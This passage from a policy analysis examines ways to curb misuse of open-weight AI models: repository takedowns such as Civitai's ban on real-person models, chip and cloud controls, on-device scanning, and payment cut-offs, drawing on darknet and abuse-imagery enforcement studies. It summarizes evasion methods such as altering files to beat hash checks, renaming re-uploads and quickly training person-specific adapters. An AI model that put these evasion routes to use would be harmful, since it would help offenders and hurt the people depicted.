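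Van Wegberg and Verburgh conclude that many Hansa sellers probably abandoned their old identities and started again. That would hurt their business, since a seller without a reputation has to win every customer anew. But some of the unknown sellers may have been newcomers. Hansa had also been much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its sellers would probably have appeared on Dream Market even if nobody had been frightened. The study also leaves out sellers who gave up, because they never registered.

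*A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017) estimated weekly sales from buyers' reviews and found that total sales across the markets returned to their earlier level within a month of the closures. Hansa's sales more than doubled in the week after AlphaBay closed. Reviews often appear days or weeks after a purchase, so the timing is approximate.

Trade between sellers took much longer to recover from the same operation, but the two findings are compatible. A retail buyer risks only a small order and can soon find another shop, while a seller buying stock from another seller has more to lose if that person is a police officer.

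Bradley and Stringhini (2019), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, analysed two Reddit forums about darknet markets. In the week when the FBI's role in Operation Bayonet became known, posts rose from 10,122 to 15,523. Posts did not rise like this in 2016 during Operation Hyperion, in which police mostly warned known and suspected users by letter, by phone or in person. Bradley and Stringhini judge from the discussions that Bayonet had the greater impact, but they point out that nobody can tell how many forum users actually trade.

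Police could use the same method against a website that sells forbidden AI output, because its customers have to send in their requests and often pay. The method would reveal much less about people who download models. A police-run repository could record visitors' internet addresses and the files they took, but downloading most models is legal, and visitors' later requests to the model would stay on a private machine.

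### Forums for abuse imagery

Police have also seized Tor sites that distribute abuse imagery, including Kidflix in 2025. Seizing a streaming site that stores its own videos removes the collection as well as the meeting place, as with Megaupload. Many Tor forums are more like Kino.to, because most of the files they offer are stored on ordinary file hosts.

If police seize only the forum, members lose their list of links and their contacts, but the files stay online and someone can post the links again elsewhere. If the file host deletes a file, every link to it stops working, wherever people have posted it. The French company Free deleted the reported files on its service. Offenders who have saved copies can upload them again, so file hosts also need hash matching to recognize known files.

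### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

In the United States, copyright owners have tried to make internet providers act against customers who share files. Sony Music and others sued the provider Cox, which had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading unlicensed songs. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict.

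The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement", and that knowing some customers will break the law is not enough.

Both tests come from earlier cases. In 1984 the Court protected the makers of a videocassette recorder because people could also use it lawfully, for instance to record a programme and watch it later. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for encouraging infringement, partly by advertising to former Napster users. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had not promoted unlawful ones.

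A general repository such as Hugging Face would probably benefit from the same reasoning, since most of its models have nothing to do with infringement. A site that offered only models for reproducing one studio's cartoon characters would be in a weaker position. A large site where a few models have only that purpose is harder to judge, because a court might look at the site as a whole, which has many lawful uses, or at each model separately. The Court did not have to decide this for Cox, which sold one general service to everybody.

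A repository could still be liable if it advertised a model as a way to copy protected characters. A separate rule, which the Court did not review, makes companies liable if they profit directly from infringement and have the right and ability to stop it. A lower court found that Cox did not profit directly, because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. A site that took a percentage of the price of each infringing model would have a harder time arguing that it did not profit directly.

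The ruling also weakens one reason to remove files. A 1998 law protects online services from many copyright claims if they take down material after a notice and cut off repeat offenders, but services can ignore these conditions and risk a lawsuit. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox was not liable but warned that internet providers now face so little risk that they have little reason to comply.

The ruling concerns copyright. It doesn't settle who is liable under laws against abuse imagery or sexual images made without consent, and those laws are more important reasons to remove a model.

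### How concentrated the supply of models is

A repository can delete a model, suspend its uploader, and check new uploads against the hashes of deleted files. Ordinary hashes match only exact copies, so an uploader can evade this check by changing the file slightly.

The best-documented case is image models that imitate a particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had labelled "Celebrity", with a total of 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were adapters, small files that change the output of a larger image generator, called the base model. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters on the site and judged that about 15% imitated real people, which comes to a similar total of roughly 33,000.

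Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at models from two popular families and found that 96% of those depicting real people were of women. Many model descriptions hinted at sexual use. Some of the women were film stars, but one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The supply depended heavily on one website. In the two families, Civitai hosted 1,884 models of real people and Hugging Face hosted 197, so Civitai had about 90% of the total. The percentage is approximate because Hawkins and colleagues applied different minimum download counts to the two sites, but one company could still delete a very large share of these models.

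Downloads were spread much more thinly across models. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models together had about 1.43 million downloads, or 9.6% of the total. Removing only those 100 would leave up the models that account for more than 90% of downloads, so a repository would need a rule that covered all such models.

Only 2,804 people had posted the 34,439 models, and one person had posted 975. Banning the most active uploaders would slow the supply of new models, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest. But half of the uploaders had posted just one model, and a banned uploader can open another account.

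Before 2025, Civitai's rules allowed models of real people as long as the sample images on the page were not suggestive. The site was stricter about children and banned photorealistic models of them. Hawkins and colleagues found no models that broke this ban, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for making abuse imagery. A repository that checks uploads can evidently keep a category of model off its pages, but offenders can still train such models themselves and share them privately.

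### What followed Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai acted in two steps, both under pressure from its payment processors. First it stopped creators from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. The loss of income was probably a weak deterrent, because users had tipped the creators of all these models only about $1,500 in total, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

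In May 2025, Civitai banned the models altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual sexual images, "at least temporarily". Users of a Telegram channel devoted to such images urged each other to download as many models as possible before they disappeared. Some complained that the models were already gone, and one prolific creator of such images wrote there that the removal affected them.

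Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. The outlet's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers organized on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, and shared a program that did this in batches. More than 5,000 had reappeared there by the time the article was published.

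The pages on Hugging Face had generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name did not find them. The volunteers built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, address or hash and get sample images and a link to the new copy. Like Kino.to, this arrangement kept the list on one site and the files on another.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that material for making deepfake porn was not hard to find on Hugging Face and broke the site's own rules. Some of it depicted teenage celebrities. Neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual images without consent, though sharing the images was illegal in both.

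The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those that Civitai deleted, but more than a tenth of the use may have moved. Volunteers may have saved the most popular models first, other copies may be on sites that nobody has searched, and people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

Rebuilding this collection is also much easier than rebuilding Megaupload's. Assuming a plausible 150 megabytes per adapter, all 50,000 deleted models would take up 7.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Megaupload had more than 3,000 times as much data. Hugging Face could use the hashes of the deleted models to find exact copies, as the volunteers' website does, but the volunteers could then upload slightly altered files.

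### Casual and determined users

The ban removed the easiest route for people with a passing interest. A search on Civitai used to lead straight to a model with sample images and instructions. Now these people have to learn that an archive exists, find its index and hope it includes the right model. The British blocking studies suggest that some will give up at this point, although users in those studies could switch to a legal service, and sexual images made without consent have no legal equivalent. Others will probably try a "nudify" app, which needs no download.

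Removing models from repositories hinders a determined user much less, because they can make a new adapter themselves. Hawkins and colleagues found instructions for making one from as few as 20 photographs, and one video tutorial advertised that it took 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Removal also does little to protect private individuals, because repositories mostly offer models of people with some public following. Someone who wants to target a classmate or colleague would usually have to make an adapter anyway.

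The ban may become somewhat more effective over time. An adapter works only with a compatible base model, and users move to better base models as they appear. After the base model Flux came out in August 2024, uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped. An archive of adapters from before May 2025 will become less useful each time users move to a new base model, and people will have to make replacements without access to Civitai's audience.

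The number of people who stop can also be a misleading measure of the harm a removal prevents. Suppose 900 casual users make 10 images each and 100 determined users make 500 each, for a total of 59,000 images. If a removal stops 80% of the casual users and 10% of the determined ones, the number of users falls by 73%, but the number of images falls by only 21%.

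## Controls on cloud hosts, chips and personal devices

Someone who has saved a model's weights still needs a machine that can run them. Almost everyone has to rent servers to run the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, and the server company can ask customers who they are and refuse some of them. People can avoid this check by running image generators and small language models at home. They can also run GLM-5.3 at home if they can afford a machine with several gaming graphics cards.

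### What a cloud company can know about its customers

A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can filter their requests. One that rents out a bare machine knows the account holder, payment method, number of chips and hours of use, but usually not what the customer is running. Business customers expect it not to look, and some newer chips encrypt data during processing so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

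Checks on people who rent bare machines therefore have to rely on the customer's identity and the size of the order. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models, but the rules never took effect.

A narrower rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent abroad the top American chips they cannot buy, took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Overseas data centres with customers in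 these countries must also identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Eighteen H100s can hold Kimi K3's weights in memory. A Chinese company could therefore rent about 40 times as many chips as it needs to run Kimi K3 before the rule applied, and a fraudster in any other country could rent any number. The rule may slow the training of new Chinese models, but it does little about the misuse of existing ones. A rule against misuse would need a threshold of a few dozen chips or fewer, which would also cover many universities and start-ups.

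Criminals can also rent machines through a front company or with a stolen identity. Customer records still help after a crime, because police who trace an attack to a rented server can ask who paid for it.

### Kembery's argument about small models

In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that most plans for controlling AI through hardware assume that dangerous models will stay big. Big models need large data centres, which are expensive, rare and hard to hide. The computation used to train a model is also a rough guide to its abilities, so the European Union and others have used it as a threshold for stricter rules. A small model with dangerous abilities would fall below such a threshold and be easier to hide.

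Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability halves every 8.4 months (uncertainty range 5.3 to 13 months). Over five years, that would reduce the requirement by a factor of about 140, or between about 25 and 2,500 given the uncertainty. He also cites a projection that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, someone could train the equivalent of 2024's best model in 2029 for the price of a family car.

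He cautions that progress may stall, and that better large models could make small ones less attractive to build. His cost figures are also for training a model from scratch, which most people who misuse open-weight models never do. The computing power needed to run a model depends more on its number of parameters, and models with few parameters have also become more capable. If this continues, customer checks at cloud companies will only delay home access to each new ability. A regulator could lower the threshold for these checks as models shrink, but each reduction would subject more harmless customers to them.

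### The case for banning companies from hosting a model

A state could go beyond customer checks and forbid companies to host or use particular models. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the government should test powerful models, open or closed, and ban those that fail. Critics reply that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so only honest companies would obey a ban. MacCarthy answers that people still have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can cover all of these companies. He argues that a banned model would become as unattractive to ordinary businesses as stolen credit cards, and that governments also ban abuse imagery without expecting to eliminate every copy.

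A ban on an open-weight model would probably deter large companies from building products on it, because an auditor or a former employee could report them. It would also give cloud companies a reason to look for the model and close the accounts of people who sell access to it. But most companies that use open-weight models do no harm with them, and one more offence won't deter someone who already plans to commit fraud. The effect on misuse would depend mainly on the model's size. A large model such as Kimi K3 would become hard for almost everyone to run, while an image generator small enough to run on a home computer would work as before.

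MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach offshore hosts. A data centre in a country without a ban could sell access over the internet to anyone. He proposes cooperation with China on a few narrow dangers, such as biological weapons, and argues that the United States would have more bargaining power if foreign models had to meet US safety rules to enter the US market.

Controls on chips offer another way to reach offshore hosts. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The November rule already makes the supply of chips to foreign data centres depend on whom they serve. In principle, the United States could also make that supply depend on which models they host. It would then have to check what thousands of foreign data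 centres are running, and the condition would not affect hosts that use Chinese chips.

### The American dispute over Chinese models

In 2026, Washington's debate was mostly about models from China. The table separates rules in force from proposals and lapsed measures as of early December. It draws on Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) and Morrison Foerster.

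| Measure | Status | Whom it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | Congress ordered it in December 2025 | The military |
| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies, including other firms' products that contain it | Department of Homeland Security ordered it in October 2026 | Federal agencies |
| Licences for chips that serve Chinese companies in foreign data centres | In force since November 19, 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres |
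| Export controls on closed weights | Issued January 2025, never enforced, removed November 2026 | Developers of the largest closed models |
| Placing Moonshot on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that face export restrictions | Reportedly under consideration | Suppliers to Moonshot |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration | American hosts |
| Public disclosure of Chinese model use | Under discussion | American companies |
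| Bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | House committee chairs recommended it in November 2026 | Contractors and infrastructure operators |

No current rule bars private Americans from downloading or running a Chinese model. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchases, and suspects that a ban on downloads might be unlawful. The lapsed control on weights would not have helped either because, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, it exempted any model whose weights were already public.

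The Entity List is a weak tool against published weights because it restricts what Americans sell to a company, not what they download from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, is already on the list, yet Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", but Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) reports that those that followed in October instead hit five companies connected to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. Sanctions on a developer could block payments to it, but many users pay nothing.

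The House committee's joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party shows how companies use these models without buying them from their developers. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) describes what two companies told investigators. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

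The two Republican chairs compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment small American carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The chairs argue that models will be harder to remove because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into products that don't disclose their origin. They therefore also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would help honest companies find out what they are running, but it wouldn't help anyone identify private users who have no product to label.

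The chairs also point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to press accounts the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a good reason to worry about what open-weight models can do, but a rule for American contractors would not have stopped them.

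Rules based on nationality suit concerns about espionage and dependence better than concerns about misuse. They would bar a harmless Chinese translation model but allow an American model that could help with an attack. Other proposals focus on testing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to set security-testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* favours voluntary federal standards for models of any origin, with large customers demanding compliance first and government contracts possibly requiring it later. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress extend software liability to model distribution, so that platforms might have to run basic checks on the models they offer.

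Restrictions on one kind of model can make another more attractive. Lawfare reports that the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models on June 12, and that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day, promoting it as a model any business could download regardless of borders. Z.AI must have built the model before the order, but the order gave it a good selling point.

Sharma thinks both sides of the dispute pay too much attention to the weights. In her view, users depend on the next release, which they do not yet have, and on the cloud services, chips and trained engineers around the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. She proposes that the United States offer its own open models and affordable computing.

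China may also reduce the supply of open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging plan that would let developers publish basic models freely, require a security review for the most capable, and keep the most sensitive in China. If adopted, the plan could do more than any American hosting ban to keep the next dangerous model off the internet, but it would also leave foreign companies that rely on Chinese models without updates.

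### Networks that pool many owners' computers

People who can't rent a large server could combine smaller machines. A language model's layers run in a fixed order, so each computer can hold a few layers and pass its results to the next. Petals, a research system released in 2022, works this way over the internet. Its developers reported up to six tokens a second for a model with 70 billion parameters, about as fast as a person reads.

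Larger models are slower because the data has to pass through more machines. Kimi K3 would need at least 44 home computers, each with a top gaming card. If each step from one computer to the next took 30 milliseconds, each token would take 1.3 seconds and a 1,000-token answer would take 22 minutes. A hacking agent writing a million tokens would need about 15 days. A pool can work on many requests at once, so its total output may be reasonable, but each user still has to wait. Owners who switch off their computers mid-job add further delays.

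Training is harder to spread across many computers. In the usual method, each participant trains a copy of the model on different data and periodically sends the others its changes to the weights. For a model with 72 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one full set of changes is 144 gigabytes, which takes more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Developers therefore compress the changes and exchange them rarely.

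*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives two examples of real progress with these methods. Prime Intellect further trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 on a worldwide group of machines that anyone could join, and another project trained Covenant-72B from scratch over the public internet. Covenant-72B has about one fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it, so a participant who trains a full copy of a model the size of Covenant-72B needs a server rather than a gaming computer. Many participants in such projects therefore probably own or rent data-centre equipment, which makes them easier to find than home users.

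Hu and Rong also describe markets such as Akash and io.net, where anyone can offer computing power and software matches sellers with buyers. In some, the hardware prevents a machine's owner from observing the jobs it runs. They write that regulators sometimes can't find out who is responsible for a system, and sometimes know who is responsible but find that this person can't stop it. Their example of the second problem is Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. It kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

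The comparison with Tornado Cash only partly fits a pool that runs a large AI model. Tornado Cash is a small program on a blockchain that thousands of people maintain for other reasons. A large model needs expensive chips and electricity for every hour it runs, and most people who supply them want to be paid. A regulator could go after the company that writes the software, the site that lists available machines, the exchanges that turn the network's tokens into money, or the owners of its largest machines. On Gnutella, too, a few machines supplied most of the files. In markets with sealed hardware, buyers rely on the chip's manufacturer to certify that the seal is genuine, so a regulator could also go after the manufacturer, which is a large company with a known address.

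Hu and Rong argue that pools can weaken regulation without being popular, because a user under pressure can move to one when necessary. That depends on the pool being good enough when the user arrives. OpenBazaar was available to every drug seller whose market had closed, but hardly any of them used it. Criminals also have less privacy in a pool than on their own computer, because other people's machines process their data and the owners may be able to reconstruct the request from it. Police could join the pool and watch, which they couldn't do if the model ran on one private computer.

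### Checks built into chips

For models that fit on a home computer, the remaining hardware control would have to be in the computer itself. The most developed idea is to verify a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip must sign with a secret key and return at once. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key.

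The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location check on advanced chips that the United States exports. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional location software for data-centre customers. Location checks could expose smuggled chips and help enforce the November rule. They would do little against domestic misuse, because a gaming card's location doesn't show what its owner does with it. They would also give the manufacturer a record of where its customers are.

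A chip could instead check what it is being used for. Nvidia tried a version of this in 2021, hoping to leave more graphics cards for gamers. It roughly halved the speed at which some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one card. By May 2022, a mining company was offering software that removed the limit entirely.

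Mining was also easy to detect because it repeats one distinctive calculation. AI models mostly multiply large tables of numbers, as do many scientific programs. Modern games use small AI models to sharpen their images, so a gaming card that blocked AI would be worse at games. A card could limit the speed or size of all models, but it could not detect forbidden images from the multiplications. Any such control would also apply only to new cards, and old ones would keep working for years.

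### Supervised software and scanning on the device

Software that runs the model has access to both the request and the answer, so it is a more natural place for a filter. Sokhansanj proposes "configurable safe computing environments" for local models, ways to track where content came from, and shared oversight by open-source developers. He also suggests legal safe harbours, which protect responsible developers and users from some liability, and rules that several institutions and communities make together.

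A supervised environment suits computer owners who want one. A school or hospital could lock the settings on its own computers, and would have a reason to do so under a safe harbour. Open-source programs that run models could also come with filters switched on, which would stop some casual misuse. But the owner of a private computer can install different software. To make supervision compulsory, a state would have to require computers that run only approved programs, as game consoles mostly do, and ban unlocking them. That would take control of their machines away from programmers, researchers and everyone else to restrict a small number of offenders.

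Apple's plan to scan for abuse imagery shows how hard it is to introduce even narrow scanning on personal devices. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo that survived small changes such as resizing, and compare it with those of known abuse images. Apple could read the results only after about 30 matches, and its staff would then look at the images before reporting anyone. The company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

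Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from the iPhone's software and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes. Privacy groups objected more broadly that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and that users would be unable to see which images their phones were checking for. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to demands for wider surveillance.

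Scanning the output of a local model would be harder than the scanning Apple planned. Apple was looking for known images, while every image from a generator is new. The device would need a classifier to detect prohibited content, and even a low error rate would produce many false flags. Suppose people make 100 million images a day on their own computers, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000. It would flag 1,000 innocent people a day if each had made only one of the flagged images. Apple's requirement of 30 matches protected users from such errors, but a similar rule here would let an offender make 29 images without consequences. Apple's plan also covered only photos being uploaded to its servers, so anyone could avoid the scan by turning off the upload.

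A device could look for forbidden model files instead, since these are known in advance. But quantization, which many home users need anyway, changes the whole file, so its hash would no longer match the original's.

Lawmakers have met similar problems with 3D printers. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Proposals in New York and California in early 2026 would go further by requiring printers to detect gun parts and block their production. Detection is difficult because a printer usually receives a list of movements rather than a labelled shape, and many gun parts look like ordinary tubes, levers and brackets. A user can also evade the check by dividing a part into pieces or building a printer from standard motors and free software.

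Photocopiers and image editors block copying of many banknotes. This works because central banks print a recognizable pattern on the notes and the number of designs is limited. Gun parts and requests for fake nudes carry no such pattern. A check on the device is most likely to work when the forbidden item is a fixed file and the owner cannot easily change the software, and a private computer running an open-weight model meets neither condition.

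## Cutting off payment and advertising

A commercial seller can replace a closed website within minutes but needs other companies to collect customers' money. The most thorough measurements of this dependence come from studies of shops that advertised through spam email.

### How a card payment reaches an illicit seller

A Visa or Mastercard purchase involves at least five parties: the customer, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the seller's bank and the seller (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., *Priceless*, 2012). The seller passes the card number to its own bank, which asks the issuing bank, through the network, to approve the amount. If the issuing bank agrees, it later sends the money to the seller's bank.

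The buyer's bank, the card network and the seller's bank can each stop a sale. The buyer's bank can decline payments to certain banks or types of business. The card network can fine or expel the seller's bank, and the seller's bank can close the seller's account. The seller's bank also has to cover refunds if the seller disappears, so banks and payment companies that accept risky sellers commonly hold back about 10% of the sellers' revenue for three to six months. A seller who loses an account can also lose the money held back.

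In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the scarcest service in the spam trade. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, picked out the shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, and bought from them. For 76 purchases, their card issuer could identify the bank that received the money. There were only 13 banks, and three handled payment for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by spam volume. A new web address could cost less than a dollar and thousands of companies offered hosting, but a new bank account took days or weeks to arrange.

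### What happened when accounts were closed

McCoy and colleagues then followed 40 sales organizations for two years. Each ran the shops and the payment system and paid independent spammers a commission. The researchers placed 676 orders, and 429 went through. In late 2011, trademark owners began making test purchases of their own and complaining to the card networks, which traced each purchase to the seller's bank and demanded action. Nearly all the accounts named in complaints fell out of use within 30 days. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after an account fell out of use.

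| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, medicines (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Paid through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Most sellers found another bank. Medicine orders failed no more often after a complaint than without one, although the numbers are small. Yet the trade in counterfeit software collapsed. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, identified the complaining company as Microsoft and reported that 90% of the software organizations had shut down. Microsoft had pursued all of them and complained about each new account, so any bank that took one on could expect trouble almost immediately. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and that trade was larger and more profitable.

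Some medicine shops adapted by telephoning new customers or demanding a scan of their driving licence to keep out test buyers. This also put off real customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping Microsoft's products, since only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse. Other shops disguised medicine sales as groceries or cosmetics. McCoy (2016) reports that by 2016 rogue payment companies were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

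Closing a seller's payment accounts does more damage if its customers won't change how they pay. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked customer database of vDOS, a site that knocked other websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its PayPal payments, vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. One site's database can't show whether they stopped buying attacks or bought them elsewhere.

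### The campaign against paid abuse sites

Card payments for abuse imagery were once routine. *Combating Child Pornography by Eliminating Pornographers' Access to the Financial Payment System* (Allen, 2006), US Senate testimony by the head of NCMEC, describes a case in which 70,000 customers each paid $29.95 a month, or about $2.1 million a month in total. The Financial Coalition Against Child Pornography, founded that year, brought together card networks, banks and internet companies to eradicate the commercial trade by 2008. Its members handled 87% of American payments by value.

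NCMEC's analysts confirmed that a site was illegal, the card companies identified the seller's bank, and the bank stopped the payments. Police had the first chance to build a criminal case. A payment page doesn't show which bank is behind it, so tracing the merchant required a test purchase, as it did with spam. Europol's *Commercial Sexual Exploitation of Children Online* (2015) notes that only police may make such purchases in Europe, and that some EU countries don't allow even police to make them. A two-month pilot in 2006 produced 422 reports, which led to 99 separate sites.

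The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, which helped found the coalition, now says in *Industry Collaboration* that card purchases of abuse imagery have been "virtually eliminated globally". But in 2008 the coalition's technology working group wrote in *Trends in Migration, Hosting and Payment for Commercial Child Pornography Websites* that it had seen no significant drop in the number of paid sites. Investigators were identifying fewer of them, probably because sellers had gone further underground.

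Better evidence of a fall came two years later, when the European Financial Coalition had a private company analyse its database of suspect sites. The company had recorded 649 commercial abuse sites in 2008, an estimated 293 in 2009 and 77 in 2010 up to early August. The 88% drop from 2008 to 2010 compares a full year with about seven months. At the same rate, the total for all of 2010 would have been about 130 sites, 80% below 2008.

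This is still a large fall, but the count covered only sites with a payment page. It would have missed sellers who arranged payment by email or text message, so it doesn't show how far paid trade as a whole declined. Free images, police operations and publicity about arrests may also have reduced the number of sites, so the count doesn't show how much of the fall the banks caused.

By 2014, sellers had moved towards more anonymous payment methods. Europol found that many sites still displayed card logos but asked for another form of payment when a customer tried to buy. In January of that year, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) first found sites on the ordinary web that took only Bitcoin. Visa and Mastercard confirmed that card payments were falling, but Europol concluded that the trade was changing its methods rather than shrinking.

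### Why commercial pages increased in 2025

The IWF found more than twice as many commercial pages in 2025 as in 2024. The table combines figures from the IWF's *Commercial URLs* and *Analysis of Commercial Sites*. A page can offer several ways to pay, and many pages hide their payment details.

| Pages the IWF confirmed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All pages with abuse imagery | 291,273 | 311,610 |
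| Commercial pages | 7,028 (2%) | 15,031 (5%) |
| Commercial pages that earn money indirectly | 4,832 | 13,481 |
| Commercial pages that sell imagery directly | 2,196 | 1,550 |
| Pages showing a virtual currency option | 518 | 1,002 |
| Pages showing a money transfer option | 291 | 901 |
| Pages showing a credit card option | 42 | 148 |

The IWF calls imagery commercial if someone appears to have produced or used it for the distributor's financial gain. This includes imagery on pages that earn money from advertisements, paid links or premium accounts on other services. The whole increase came from pages that earn money indirectly, while the number of pages selling imagery directly fell by 29%. A bank can close a seller's account, but a page that earns money through advertising may have no customers of its own to charge. The advertising network or file host that pays it could cut off its income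 instead.

Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the meaning of "commercial" has changed. In 2014 the IWF did not count material on file hosts that charged for faster downloads, but it now includes premium accounts. A count of pages is also a poor measure of the number of sellers or the amount of money. In 2013, for example, eight distributors were behind 575 brands of abuse site.

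Such a small group can restore sales quickly if it finds a new way to collect money or attract buyers. Some recent sites give customers free material for posting an invitation link on social media, so customers do the advertising. The IWF assessed 10,004 reports of these sites in 2025, but more than half were repeats and only 999 displayed or led to abuse imagery, so these sites probably explain only a small part of the increase. Other sites show legal content to anyone who arrives directly and abuse imagery to those who follow a particular link. According to the IWF's *Commercial Insights*, this disguise helps them keep using legitimate financial companies.

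Card payments have probably not disappeared, since 148 pages show a card option. However, some of those pages may be scams that collect card numbers, and others may ask for a different form of payment at the last step.

### Cryptocurrency removes the bank but keeps a record

Nobody has to approve a Bitcoin payment. The buyer's software sends it to a network of computers, which add it to a public ledger called the blockchain. The payment therefore doesn't go through a bank that could close the seller's account.

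The ledger permanently shows the amount and time of each payment and the addresses of the sender and recipient, which are strings of characters instead of names. Investigators first group addresses that probably belong to one person, for example because a single payment drew on all of them. They then follow the money to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Many countries require exchanges to check their customers' identity, so police can ask the exchange for the customer's name.

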